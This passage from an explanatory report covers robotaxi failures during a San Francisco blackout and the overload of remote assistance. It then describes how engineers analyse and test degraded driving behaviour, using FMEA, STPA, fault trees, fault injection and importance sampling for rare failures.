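But the published figures alone do not explain the overload. If the cars crossed all 7,000 signals between 2:30 and 6 p.m., they crossed about 33 a minute on average. Even if every crossing had produced a request, 70 assistants spending a minute on each could have kept up. For a lasting backlog to form, requests must have come in bursts, taken more than two minutes each, or gone to far fewer than 70 assistants. Cars may also have sent more than one request at the same junction.

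A weak mobile network could explain part of this. If pictures arrive slowly or the connection keeps dropping, each request takes longer and the same staff can clear fewer of them. So both accounts could be true, with different causes in different districts or at different hours. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about a third possibility, that the assistants sent advice the cars would not accept.

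Time-stamped records of requests, answers and lost connections would settle the question. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many assistants the company has for each car in service.

### Safe for one car, unsafe for hundreds

An engineer looking at a single car might well approve of the confirmation request. When the car is unsure, it waits a few seconds while a person checks the junction. The wait is short because other cars rarely need help at the same moment, but during the blackout, cars across the area did.

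In a common-cause failure, one event disables several things that were supposed to fail separately. Average failure rates can hide such failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each drive ten hours a day and stop in a lane for half an hour once in 10,000 driving hours. That makes 292 stops a year, spread over different times and places, so on average only about 0.02 cars are standing in a lane at any moment. Now suppose that a network failure also stops half the fleet once a year. The 400 extra stops make the yearly total a little more than twice as high, but they all happen at once, and the stopped cars fill the streets that tow trucks would use.

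Recovery crews also fall behind when many cars stop at once. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, they can clear 20 cars an hour. A single stopped car would be gone in 30 minutes, but clearing 400 would take 20 hours.

The way companies manage requests for help may be part of the explanation. Smith has observed inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests in the wider industry, and he speculates that a poor system could lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. Pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and he adds that such a jam may be difficult to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. If car A is stopped in the junction and cars B and C are stuck behind it, answering B first achieves nothing, because B cannot move. By the time A has gone, the answer to B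 may be out of date, and B may have to send another request. A system that tracked the cars' positions would put A first in the queue even if its request had arrived last.

Smith also says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver would not. This follows from the minimum he proposes for Level 4, described earlier.

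In another mass stoppage, about 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. According to an unconfirmed report, they stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud. A freeze on permits followed, and the service later partly resumed. If the report is right, more remote assistants would not have helped, because they cannot reach a car that has no connection. The cars would have needed to leave the traffic lanes by themselves, without all choosing the same few places to stop.

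Traffic alone can cause many cars to fail at once. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The Machine Record lists no injuries. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Lurie later contacted the state about the robotaxis' part in the gridlock.

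A car with an empty battery cannot drive slowly to a better place. If a car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, they will use 9 kilowatt-hours during three hours in a traffic jam, enough for roughly 40 km of normal driving. If an operator plans charging around ordinary evenings, many of its cars may run low at the same time, with an overloaded road between them and the chargers.

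### Fewer confirmations, or fewer cars?

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the demand for human confirmation caused the harm, and that Waymo's cars could have resolved the jams if allowed to proceed without it. He told CBS News that the cars could also have pulled over without mobile service, but that regulators had required a 5G connection because people do not trust robots in an emergency.

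Waymo has moved some way towards his position. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the signals are out. Jain said at the hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at these signals during such an outage. In the queue model, halving the requests eliminates the lasting queue, so this change could help as much as hiring many more people.

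Whether it makes the streets safer depends on how often the assistants prevented a mistake. If human checks prevent one injury in 100,000 crossings of dark signals, they would prevent an average of 0.07 injuries over 7,000 crossings, and would be hard to justify if they also hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes. If they prevent one injury in 1,000 crossings, they would prevent seven over the same number of crossings, and the case for keeping them would be strong. Waymo could estimate the rate by counting how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their assistants intervene.

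The fix also creates a new shared cause of failure. If the company wrongly tells the whole fleet that a district has lost power, every car there may become more decisive at junctions where it should be careful. If the mobile network fails before the message goes out, the cars will not receive it. A car could reduce both risks by checking the message against what its cameras detect, and by inferring a power cut itself after several dark signals in a row.

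Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said that the blackout did not appear to reveal a software failure in the cars, and that the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

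Waymo's incident manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a reasonable aim for passengers already on board, but it does not require accepting new ones. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic.

The queue model supports Koopman's point about timing. With 800 cars in the area, 170 end up waiting for help. If the operator parks 170 cars at the start, the other 630 produce no more than 70 requests a minute, and the assistants can just keep up. The same number of cars carries passengers in both cases, but with early parking the idle ones stand in parking places instead of junctions. In practice, an operator would have to park more than 170, because requests come in bursts, and park them while they can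 still reach a parking place without help.

Zoox told the senator that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This is graceful degradation for a fleet, with a planned lower level of service and a measurable trigger. Zoox did not disclose the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would act soon enough in a sudden blackout.

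Waymo says it has also introduced a system for ranking urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. Blasting News (2026) reports that the company has increased its ability to call in extra staff during a crisis, but notes that it gave no numbers. The hotline needs the most improvement. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, compared the wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said a new state law allows. The law lets emergency services tell robotaxis to keep out of an emergency zone.

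## Analysing failure modes on paper

Long before they test a vehicle, engineers look on paper for problems such as an assistance centre that could be overloaded by requests from hundreds of cars. Four common methods start the analysis from different points.

| Method | Starting point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | One part | What happens if this part fails in this way? |
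| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Commands and feedback between people and machines | Which commands would be dangerous, and how could they come about? |
| Search for triggering conditions (ISO 21448) | A function that works as designed | Which conditions make it fall short? |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | Which failures, alone or together, could cause it? |

A small invented example shows how they differ. A driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic signal is dark and treats it as a four-way stop. If the car cannot determine whether to go, it sends pictures over the mobile network to a remote assistant, who answers "go" or "wait". The automated driving system (ADS) checks the answer against its sensor data before the car moves.

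### FMEA: one part at a time

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe FMEA in five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. Write down what each part should do.
3. List the ways each part can fail, with causes and effects.
4. Rate the risk of each failure.
5. Decide what to change.

The analysis works upwards, so an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next. Three rows for the dark junction might look like this, with invented ratings from 1 to 10:

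| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Repeats an old picture | Cracked connector | Car and assistant both miss a crossing cyclist | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Mobile link | Loses the request | Mast has no power | Car waits and blocks a lane | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Mobile link | Delivers "go" 20 seconds late | Congested network | Car sets off on outdated advice | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

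A high detection rating means that checks before release will probably miss the problem. The last column is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The standard objection is that the ratings are ranks rather than quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad. In the table, a failure that could kill a cyclist gets the same number as a blocked lane, and the outdated "go" gets a lower one. The order of the failures also depends on arbitrary labels. If the team relabelled severities 9 and 10 as 15 and 20, every severity would keep its rank, but the outdated "go" would rise to 180, above the blocked lane.

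Teams can also get the scales wrong. Sulaman and colleagues describe a detection scale on which 5 means that existing controls will very probably find the cause. Because they multiply by that rating, an easily detected fault ranks as more urgent than a hidden one.

Newer practice looks up the three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them, though the ratings are still a team's judgements. The handbook that the North American industry group AIAG wrote with its German counterpart VDA uses an "action priority", as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* explains. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to Quality Digest. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

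Both documents also add a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, which suits graceful degradation better because it covers what happens while the vehicle is in use. For the frozen picture, the team would consider whether the car detects the fault while driving and whether it then stops in time.

### STPA: commands that are unsafe

FMEA begins with something going wrong in a part. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part does its job. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps, applied here to the junction:

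1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are injuries and delayed emergency vehicles. The hazards are that the car enters the junction when somebody is in its path, or stands where others need to pass.
2. Draw the control structure. The operations centre decides how many cars are in service, the assistant advises the ADS, and the ADS controls the brakes and motor. Pictures, requests and waiting times flow back as feedback.
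3. Go through every command and look for unsafe versions of it.
4. Work out how each unsafe version could come about.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities. A necessary command may be missing, a controller may give an unsafe command, or a command may come too early or too late, or stop too soon or last too long. He adds that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the situation is wrong, which is a useful starting point for the last step.

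| Unsafe control action | Why it is dangerous | How it can happen with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers "go" too late | The traffic has changed since the picture | The request spent a minute in a queue |
| The ADS asks for confirmation when hundreds of other cars are asking too | Waiting cars block the streets | The car has no information about the queue |
| The operations centre does not pause the service | Requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them | Staff see an average wait for the past hour, which still looks short |

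Both analyses include the late answer. The FMEA also includes the cracked connector and the mast without power, which are absent from the STPA because its control diagram shows no connectors or masts. The flood of requests and the failure to pause the service, which resemble what happened in the San Francisco blackout, appear only in the STPA because they arise from many cars behaving as designed, and the FMEA table describes one car.

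The boundary between the two methods is not strict. An experienced FMEA team could add a row for an overloaded assistance centre, and STPA analysts might find the frozen picture when they consider why the car's information could be wrong. The methods differ in what their worksheets prompt people to think about.

STPA has no step for ranking what it finds, as Sulaman and colleagues note. Car makers can rank hazards with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, which rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well people could still avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety class from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formally combines the two methods, linking each unsafe control action to hazards,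 losses and a measure of risk.

### Triggering conditions: limits of a working system

Suppose the signal at the junction is red, but low sun shines into the camera and the car classifies the signal as unlit. The car stops, finds a gap and pulls out as it would at a four-way stop, while drivers on the other road have a green light. An FMEA that considers only broken parts would miss this hazard because nothing in the car has broken.

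To find such cases under ISO 21448, developers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that expose them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they define the operational design domain (ODD), identify triggering conditions, turn these into concrete test scenarios, and set criteria for passing. In the sun example, the team would first note that the camera needs contrast between a lit lamp and its housing, then list what could remove that contrast inside the ODD, such as low sun, a dirty lens or a badly faded lamp. Developers must also monitor vehicles after launch, because some triggers appear only in use.

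The standard distinguishes scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The unknown hazardous ones are the hardest to address because nobody can list them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework for finding some of them. It generates layouts with hidden objects, clutter or narrow passages and runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the framework saves the layout as a reproducible example. The scenes are simple grid arrangements rather than realistic images, so the approach is better suited to testing blocked views than glare.

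Fallbacks need this analysis too. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) recommends examining a minimal risk manoeuvre for both malfunctions and performance limits. Developers should compare the information the manoeuvre requires with what the sensors can still provide at that moment. This comparison would have been relevant to the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, because the car needed to know where she was to pull over safely.

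### Fault trees and shared causes

Sulaman and colleagues point out that FMEA considers only single causes. Fault trees show how failures combine. An analyst builds one from the top down:

1. Choose an unwanted event.
2. List its direct causes. Join them with OR if any one is enough, or with AND if all of them are necessary.
3. Break each cause down in the same way until reaching events with known probabilities.
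4. Calculate back up the tree. For rare events, add the probabilities at an OR, and multiply them at an AND if the events are independent.

Take as the unwanted event that a car faces a dark signal and cannot reach an assistant. Suppose that in any given hour the signal fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and so does the link to the assistant. If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour with a probability of

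10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

But a power cut can darken the signal and shut down the mobile mast. Suppose that 5% of each one's failures come from such a shared cause. The tree then has another branch:

```
Dark signal and no link to an assistant      about 5 × 10⁻⁶
  OR
  ├─ Power cut disables both                 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶
  └─ AND                                     about 9 × 10⁻⁹
     ├─ Signal fails separately              0.95 × 10⁻⁴
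     └─ Link fails separately                0.95 × 10⁻⁴
```

The shared cause makes the event about 500 times as likely. In a city with 1,000 such junctions, it would happen about 44 times a year instead of once every 11 years. These events would also cluster, because one power cut affects many junctions on the same evening.

Shared failures limit the benefit of better or additional parts. If the signal and the link each become ten times as reliable but still share 5% of their failures, the chance that both fail together falls only tenfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if their failures were independent. A third channel on the same power supply would add almost no protection, but a mast battery that outlasts most power cuts would reduce the shared failures.

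The calculation also assumes somebody notices and repairs a failure within the hour. If a failure can go unnoticed for 100 hours, as it might in a spare brake channel, each channel has a 1% chance of failing in that time. The probability that both fail in the same period is then 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour, even without a shared cause.

The least certain number in such a fault tree is usually the 5%, the share of failures that disable both channels. These failures are rare, so analysts have few records from which to estimate the share, yet the result is almost proportional to it.

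### How many hazards each method finds

Sulaman and colleagues published one of the few comparisons of FMEA and STPA that include hazard counts. They applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, for a total of 30 different hazards.

Their diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. In the detailed list, however, the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards are broader and cover two FMEA entries each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found.

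Only STPA found that the car might brake unnecessarily after a false signal. Only FMEA found that switching between manual and automatic braking could fail, and that an attacker could pose as a measuring device. Neither method found any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input. A remote assistance service needs much more, so this result may not apply to it.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results. However, only one person applied each method. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had about five years in research, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Together, the two methods identified over a third more hazards than either did alone, but two people applying the same method separately might have achieved a similar increase.

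STPA had a clearer advantage in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016). It covered more software safety requirements than fault trees or FMEA, though analysts with little experience needed more time to use it.

More recent comparisons tend to judge suitability instead of counting hazards. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), experts rated the methods for use in centres that supervise ships remotely. They considered STPA and fault trees applicable, at least with extensions, to technical faults, human error and the limits of working systems. They knew of no cases where FMEA had been used for such limits. The ratings do not measure how well a method covers each category.

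### Drafts by language models

These analyses take a lot of skilled work, and several teams have tried using language models to draft them. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. In every case the vehicle accelerates or applies torque when it should not, while the road, weather and traffic vary. Two safety engineers reviewed each reference answer. They agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

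The models classified risk poorly. The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare safety classes the same weight as common ones and reaches 1 for perfect answers. A short set of handwritten rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the team told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of class A to C hazards that they wrongly rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A developer who trusted those ratings would leave out safety measures that the engineers considered necessary.

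Another language model scored the written hazard descriptions against the engineers' versions. To check its scores, certified engineers also rated 180 outputs, and the two sets of scores agreed well. With worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was only 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the team's view that models generally describe hazardous events well. The test may be partly responsible for the low scores. In one published example, the engineers' version has the car driving downhill, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

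The models also incorrectly rated how well a driver could avoid the harm. This rating is often simpler to assign for a driverless car because nobody on board can intervene, although a pedestrian may still be able to get out of the way.

The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) relies more on fixed structure. For every command, software creates an empty slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, and a language model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for vague wording, missing links and unverified safety standards, and the tool can compare drafts from several models. It blocks the PDF report until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

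These checks ensure that the analysis has the right form, but not that the hazards are real or that the important ones are included. The model writes the control structure freely, so if it leaves out the operations centre, the tool creates no slots for pausing the service. Comparing several models helps only if they do not all omit the same thing. For now, such tools are more useful for suggesting hazards to engineers than for deciding which ones matter.

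### What the worksheets leave out

Human analysts have the same problem, because they can list only what they imagine. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and calls STPA promising for finding dangerous interactions. Five years later, a power cut led Waymo's cars to overload its assistants. Waymo's analysts may have listed this hazard but underestimated it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that lets reviewers look for gaps, but it cannot reveal a person or machine missing from the control diagram.

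Learned components pose a different difficulty. A resistor can break, short-circuit or drift, and engineers have data on how often each happens. A neural network that misses a pedestrian may have no broken part, and how often this happens depends on the light, the pedestrian's clothing and the training data. An analyst can write "misses pedestrian" in an FMEA row but has little basis for filling in the cause or the occurrence rating, and retraining may change both. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies STPA to end-to-end systems, in which one network does most of the driving, and notes that earlier studies had focused mostly on conventional designs with separate modules.

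VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a voluntary guide, says FMEA has limits for software and describes fifteen methods to choose from. It acknowledges that no analysis can identify every risk. It recommends that companies link their findings across the supply chain, and lists road equipment and cloud services among the sources of risk.

The dark junction shows why this is necessary. The road authority may regard a dark signal as acceptable because drivers know to treat it as a four-way stop. The network operator may accept that a mast shuts down when its battery runs out, because phone users can wait. The car maker may regard a request for confirmation as the cautious choice. Each analysis can be sound on its own, while nobody calculates how often a power cut disables both the signal and the mast, or how many cars will then be waiting. To work this out,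 the road authority would have to share how its signals fail, the network operator how long its batteries last, and the car maker how many of its cars might ask for help at once.

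## Testing degraded behaviour and searching for rare failures

The paper analysis of the dark junction identified hazards such as a frozen camera picture and an answer that arrives 20 seconds late. Engineers have to cause these failures on purpose to learn how a vehicle actually responds to them. They usually begin in software, where a crash harms nobody, and move toward public roads in stages.

### The test ladder

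| Stage | What is real | Degradations it reproduces well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The driving software | Any combination of faults, traffic and simulated weather, including crashes | Delays inside the vehicle's computers, and the finer effects of light, dirt and water on sensors |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the on-board computers | Processor faults, overload, late or lost data | Real light, rain, tyres and people |
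| Closed track | The whole vehicle | Weak brakes, covered lenses, wet roads, a lost radio link | Rare behaviour by other road users, and faults too dangerous to cause at speed |
| Supervised road driving | Also the traffic and weather | Natural glare, worn markings, unusual behaviour | Serious faults, and the end of any fallback that the safety driver interrupts |
| Small driverless service | Also the passengers, remote assistants and recovery crews | Complete stops, from the fault to the tow truck | Rare events, and overload that only a large fleet causes |

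Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) describe a small hardware-in-the-loop bench in *FaultGene*. A workstation runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and sends simulated camera images over a network cable to an embedded NVIDIA computer. That computer runs the driving software and returns steering and braking commands for the simulated car. If the software takes 130 milliseconds to process an image and a new one arrives every 100 milliseconds, it falls behind on the bench as it would in a vehicle with the same computer. Running the software on a powerful workstation could hide this problem. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the bench costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car.

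Supervised road driving provides limited evidence about fallbacks because the safety driver can intervene before they act. If the driver brakes because the car has not reacted to a stalled lorry, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped a second later. Developers can continue the scene in simulation from that moment, but the result then depends on the simulator. They can also run a second copy of the software on the vehicle, cut off its lidar data and record what it would have done. Because this copy does not control the vehicle, the test cannot show how the situation would have developed after its decisions.

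### Where to insert a fault

Fault injection can imitate very different problems. Zheng and colleagues treat a fault or hazard as a switch to another mode, which can change how the vehicle moves (as when a tyre bursts), what it can observe (as when an antenna breaks) or which positions are safe.

At the lowest level, engineers insert faults by flipping single bits in the values the processor is working on. One level up, they corrupt the sensor data. Yuan and Kurdahi delay the time stamps of camera images until the software discards them, and they alter a camera's stored position and angle to imitate one that has shifted. DriveFI, a tool that Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) present in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, can also overwrite the results that one part of the software passes to the next, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the list of objects or setting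 the throttle to its maximum.

More recent work inserts faults into driving decisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records what a learned driving system does on a clear road and replays those actions in scenes with obstacles, as if the system had missed them. Every safety design tested faces the same mistake, so any difference in outcome comes from the designs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with commands that are safe at the time but spoil the rest of the trip, such as a careful turn into a street from which no legal route leads to the destination.

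Engineers choosing the level at which to inject faults must balance realism against the effect on the driving. A flipped bit resembles a real hardware fault but usually doesn't affect the driving. Forcing the throttle to its maximum has an immediate effect, but engineers must then establish whether any real fault could cause it. They also need to inject faults into the complete system because tests of isolated components can miss how errors spread, a concern that *Argus* (2025) takes from earlier research.

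### Timing and measurement

The same fault can be harmless or fatal depending on when it occurs. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If a fault deletes a stalled lorry from the object list when it is 70 metres ahead, the car has one second to recover and start braking. If the lorry is 55 metres ahead, the car has a quarter of a second. On an empty road, the software may correct the error before it matters.

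Most test runs end without a collision, so engineers also record:

- the smallest distance to an obstacle and the largest deviation from the lane centre;
- the time from the fault to the first alarm;
- the time from the alarm to the start of the fallback;
- the time until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and where it then stands.

In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time a fault needs to become dangerous if nothing intervenes. The vehicle has to detect the fault and react within that interval. Stopping sooner is not always better. If a test accounts for where the vehicles stop, a car that takes 25 seconds to reach the shoulder does better than one that stops in a live lane after 5 seconds.

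### Bayesian fault injection

Jha and colleagues showed that injecting faults at random times can waste much of a test campaign. They tested two industrial driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. In 2,400 runs with DriveAV, they flipped bits at random in the graphics processor. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none led to a hazard. Fresh sensor data soon replaced the wrong values, and filters smoothed out much of the rest.

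The team then looked for the moments when a fault would matter most. They defined a safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The search works like this:

1. Run each scenario without faults and record every value that passes between the parts of the software.
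2. Train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how these values depend on each other and on the previous moment, using both normal runs and runs with random faults.
3. For every camera frame and every type of fault, set the affected value in the model to its faulty level and predict how the car will be moving a moment later.
4. Calculate δ from that prediction and simulate only the faults that appear critical.

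In one example, the car is driving at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle changes lanes in front of it and δ falls from 20 metres to 2 metres. The injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, and the car crashes.

Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, which gives 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The Bayesian search picked out 561 critical faults from three scenarios in less than four hours. When the team simulated these, 460 (82%) produced a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typically, these were frames in which the software first registered a pedestrian, the car began to brake, or the car was on a bend with no other car to follow.

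The paper reports a 3,690-fold acceleration, but that figure comes from comparing four hours with the 615 days needed for a single scenario. All three scenarios would have taken 1,845 days, and simulating the 561 faults took another 54 hours. With both included, the acceleration is about 760-fold.

The comparison with random testing needs more caution. Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random injections found no hazards. Had those injections come from the same list of 295,200 faults, about eight should have been hazardous. Nearly half of the random injections were bit flips in NVIDIA's system, so the contrast partly reflects different faults and software. The team simulated only the faults that the model selected, so the study does not establish how many critical faults the model missed.

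DriveAV performed better than Apollo when the team deleted obstacles, which the paper attributes partly to a separate network that detects free road. This supports the earlier point that a different kind of check can help where an identical spare would not.

### Dropped frames on a test bench

More recent tests on Yuan and Kurdahi's bench show how much the manoeuvre matters. The table gives the percentage of successful runs when the car loses some of its camera frames.

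| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp bend | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

A developer could use such results to design a degraded mode. For example, if the camera link starts losing frames, the car could keep following traffic but stop overtaking. The developer would have to test its own vehicle to set the exact limit, since the bench ran a research system in three simple scenarios.

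Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in different parts of the software. Faults in the control software did the most damage and faults in perception the least. The perception result agrees with that of Jha and colleagues. Both results concern brief errors that the next image can correct. Mud on a lens affects every image until somebody removes it, so neither result means that perception is the safest part of a car.

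*FaultGene* describes a language model that writes fault tests. Without extra training, 68% of the model's scenarios compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. After the model was trained on 600 corrected examples, the usable share rose to about 89% on scenario-fault combinations that were new to it.

The paper estimates that preparing one type of fault takes ten minutes instead of twelve hours, a 72-fold gain. But running the tests takes as long as before, so a campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs would take 203 hours instead of 440, a 2.2-fold gain overall. The estimate also leaves out the work of preparing the training examples, which relied on tests that people had built by hand.

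### Why random simulation fails for rare events

Suppose the probability that a simulated trip ends in a serious failure is μ = 10⁻⁶. The obvious way to estimate μ is to simulate n random trips and divide the number of failures by n. The typical error, relative to μ, is

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

For a relative error of 10%, nμ must be 100, so the developer needs about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs. A relative error of 1% takes 10¹⁰ runs, the figure given in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022). After 10⁸ runs, the estimate is within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. Getting that close 95% of the time would take nearly four times as many runs.

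Too few runs can be seriously misleading. If the true probability of failure is one in a million per run, there is a 37% chance that a million runs will find no failures. Each run on Yuan and Kurdahi's bench takes 12 minutes including setup, so 10⁸ runs would take about 2,300 years on a single bench.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as the weather, the faults and the behaviour of other drivers. Let p(x) be the probability of x on the road, and let I(x) equal 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then

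μ = Σ p(x) I(x).

Now choose another distribution q(x) that produces more failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x) over runs that follow q. A developer can therefore simulate n runs from q and use

estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · I(xᵢ).

This is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failure that p allows (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

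For example, imagine a car that hits a pedestrian only if she steps out during a sensor dropout. On the road, a dropout happens in 1 run in 10,000 and a pedestrian steps out in 1 in 100, independently, so μ = 10⁻⁶. In the simulation, the developer makes each of them happen half the time. A quarter of the runs then fail, and each failure has the weight

(10⁻⁴/0.5) × (10⁻²/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

A quarter of that is 10⁻⁶, the right answer. About 300 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, instead of 100 million.

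This example is easy because it has two random events and one way to fail. In a long run, the weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.00003. A few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by learning a q that depends on the current situation. In a test with an upside-down pendulum, their method learned to push it further in whichever direction it was already leaning. It found failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary random runs found none.

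### A bad choice of q

A choice of q that produces plenty of failures can still give a badly wrong answer. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a system with two separate ways to fail. To illustrate their case with invented numbers, suppose side wind pushes a car off course, and the wind's strength X follows a standard bell curve. The car leaves its lane if X is at least 4 or at most −3. The thresholds differ because a steering fault has made the car weaker on the negative side. The two failures have probabilities of about 0.00003 and 0.00135.

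If the test team considers only the first kind of failure, it will centre q on a wind of 4. About half of its runs will then fail, but q produces a wind of −3 or less only about once in 780 billion runs. The team will therefore estimate the failure probability at about 0.00003, when the true value is 44 times as high.

The usual checks do not detect this problem. Engineers judge the precision of such an estimate by how much the results vary, and the results look consistent because the missing failures never appear. The formula is still correct on average, but only because an extremely rare test campaign would produce an enormous overestimate.

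To fix this, q must cover every important way to fail, which requires finding them first. Arief and colleagues train a neural network on an initial set of runs to mark out a region that contains all the failures, then estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the network is poor, the bound becomes too high rather than too low.

This guarantee requires, roughly, that making a dangerous disturbance stronger never makes it safe. This assumption is reasonable for wind but doubtful for a car that degrades gracefully. A camera that goes completely black may be safer than one with a slight blur, because the black picture triggers a stop. Light fog that a monitor misses can also be more dangerous than thick fog that it detects.

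### Adaptive stress testing

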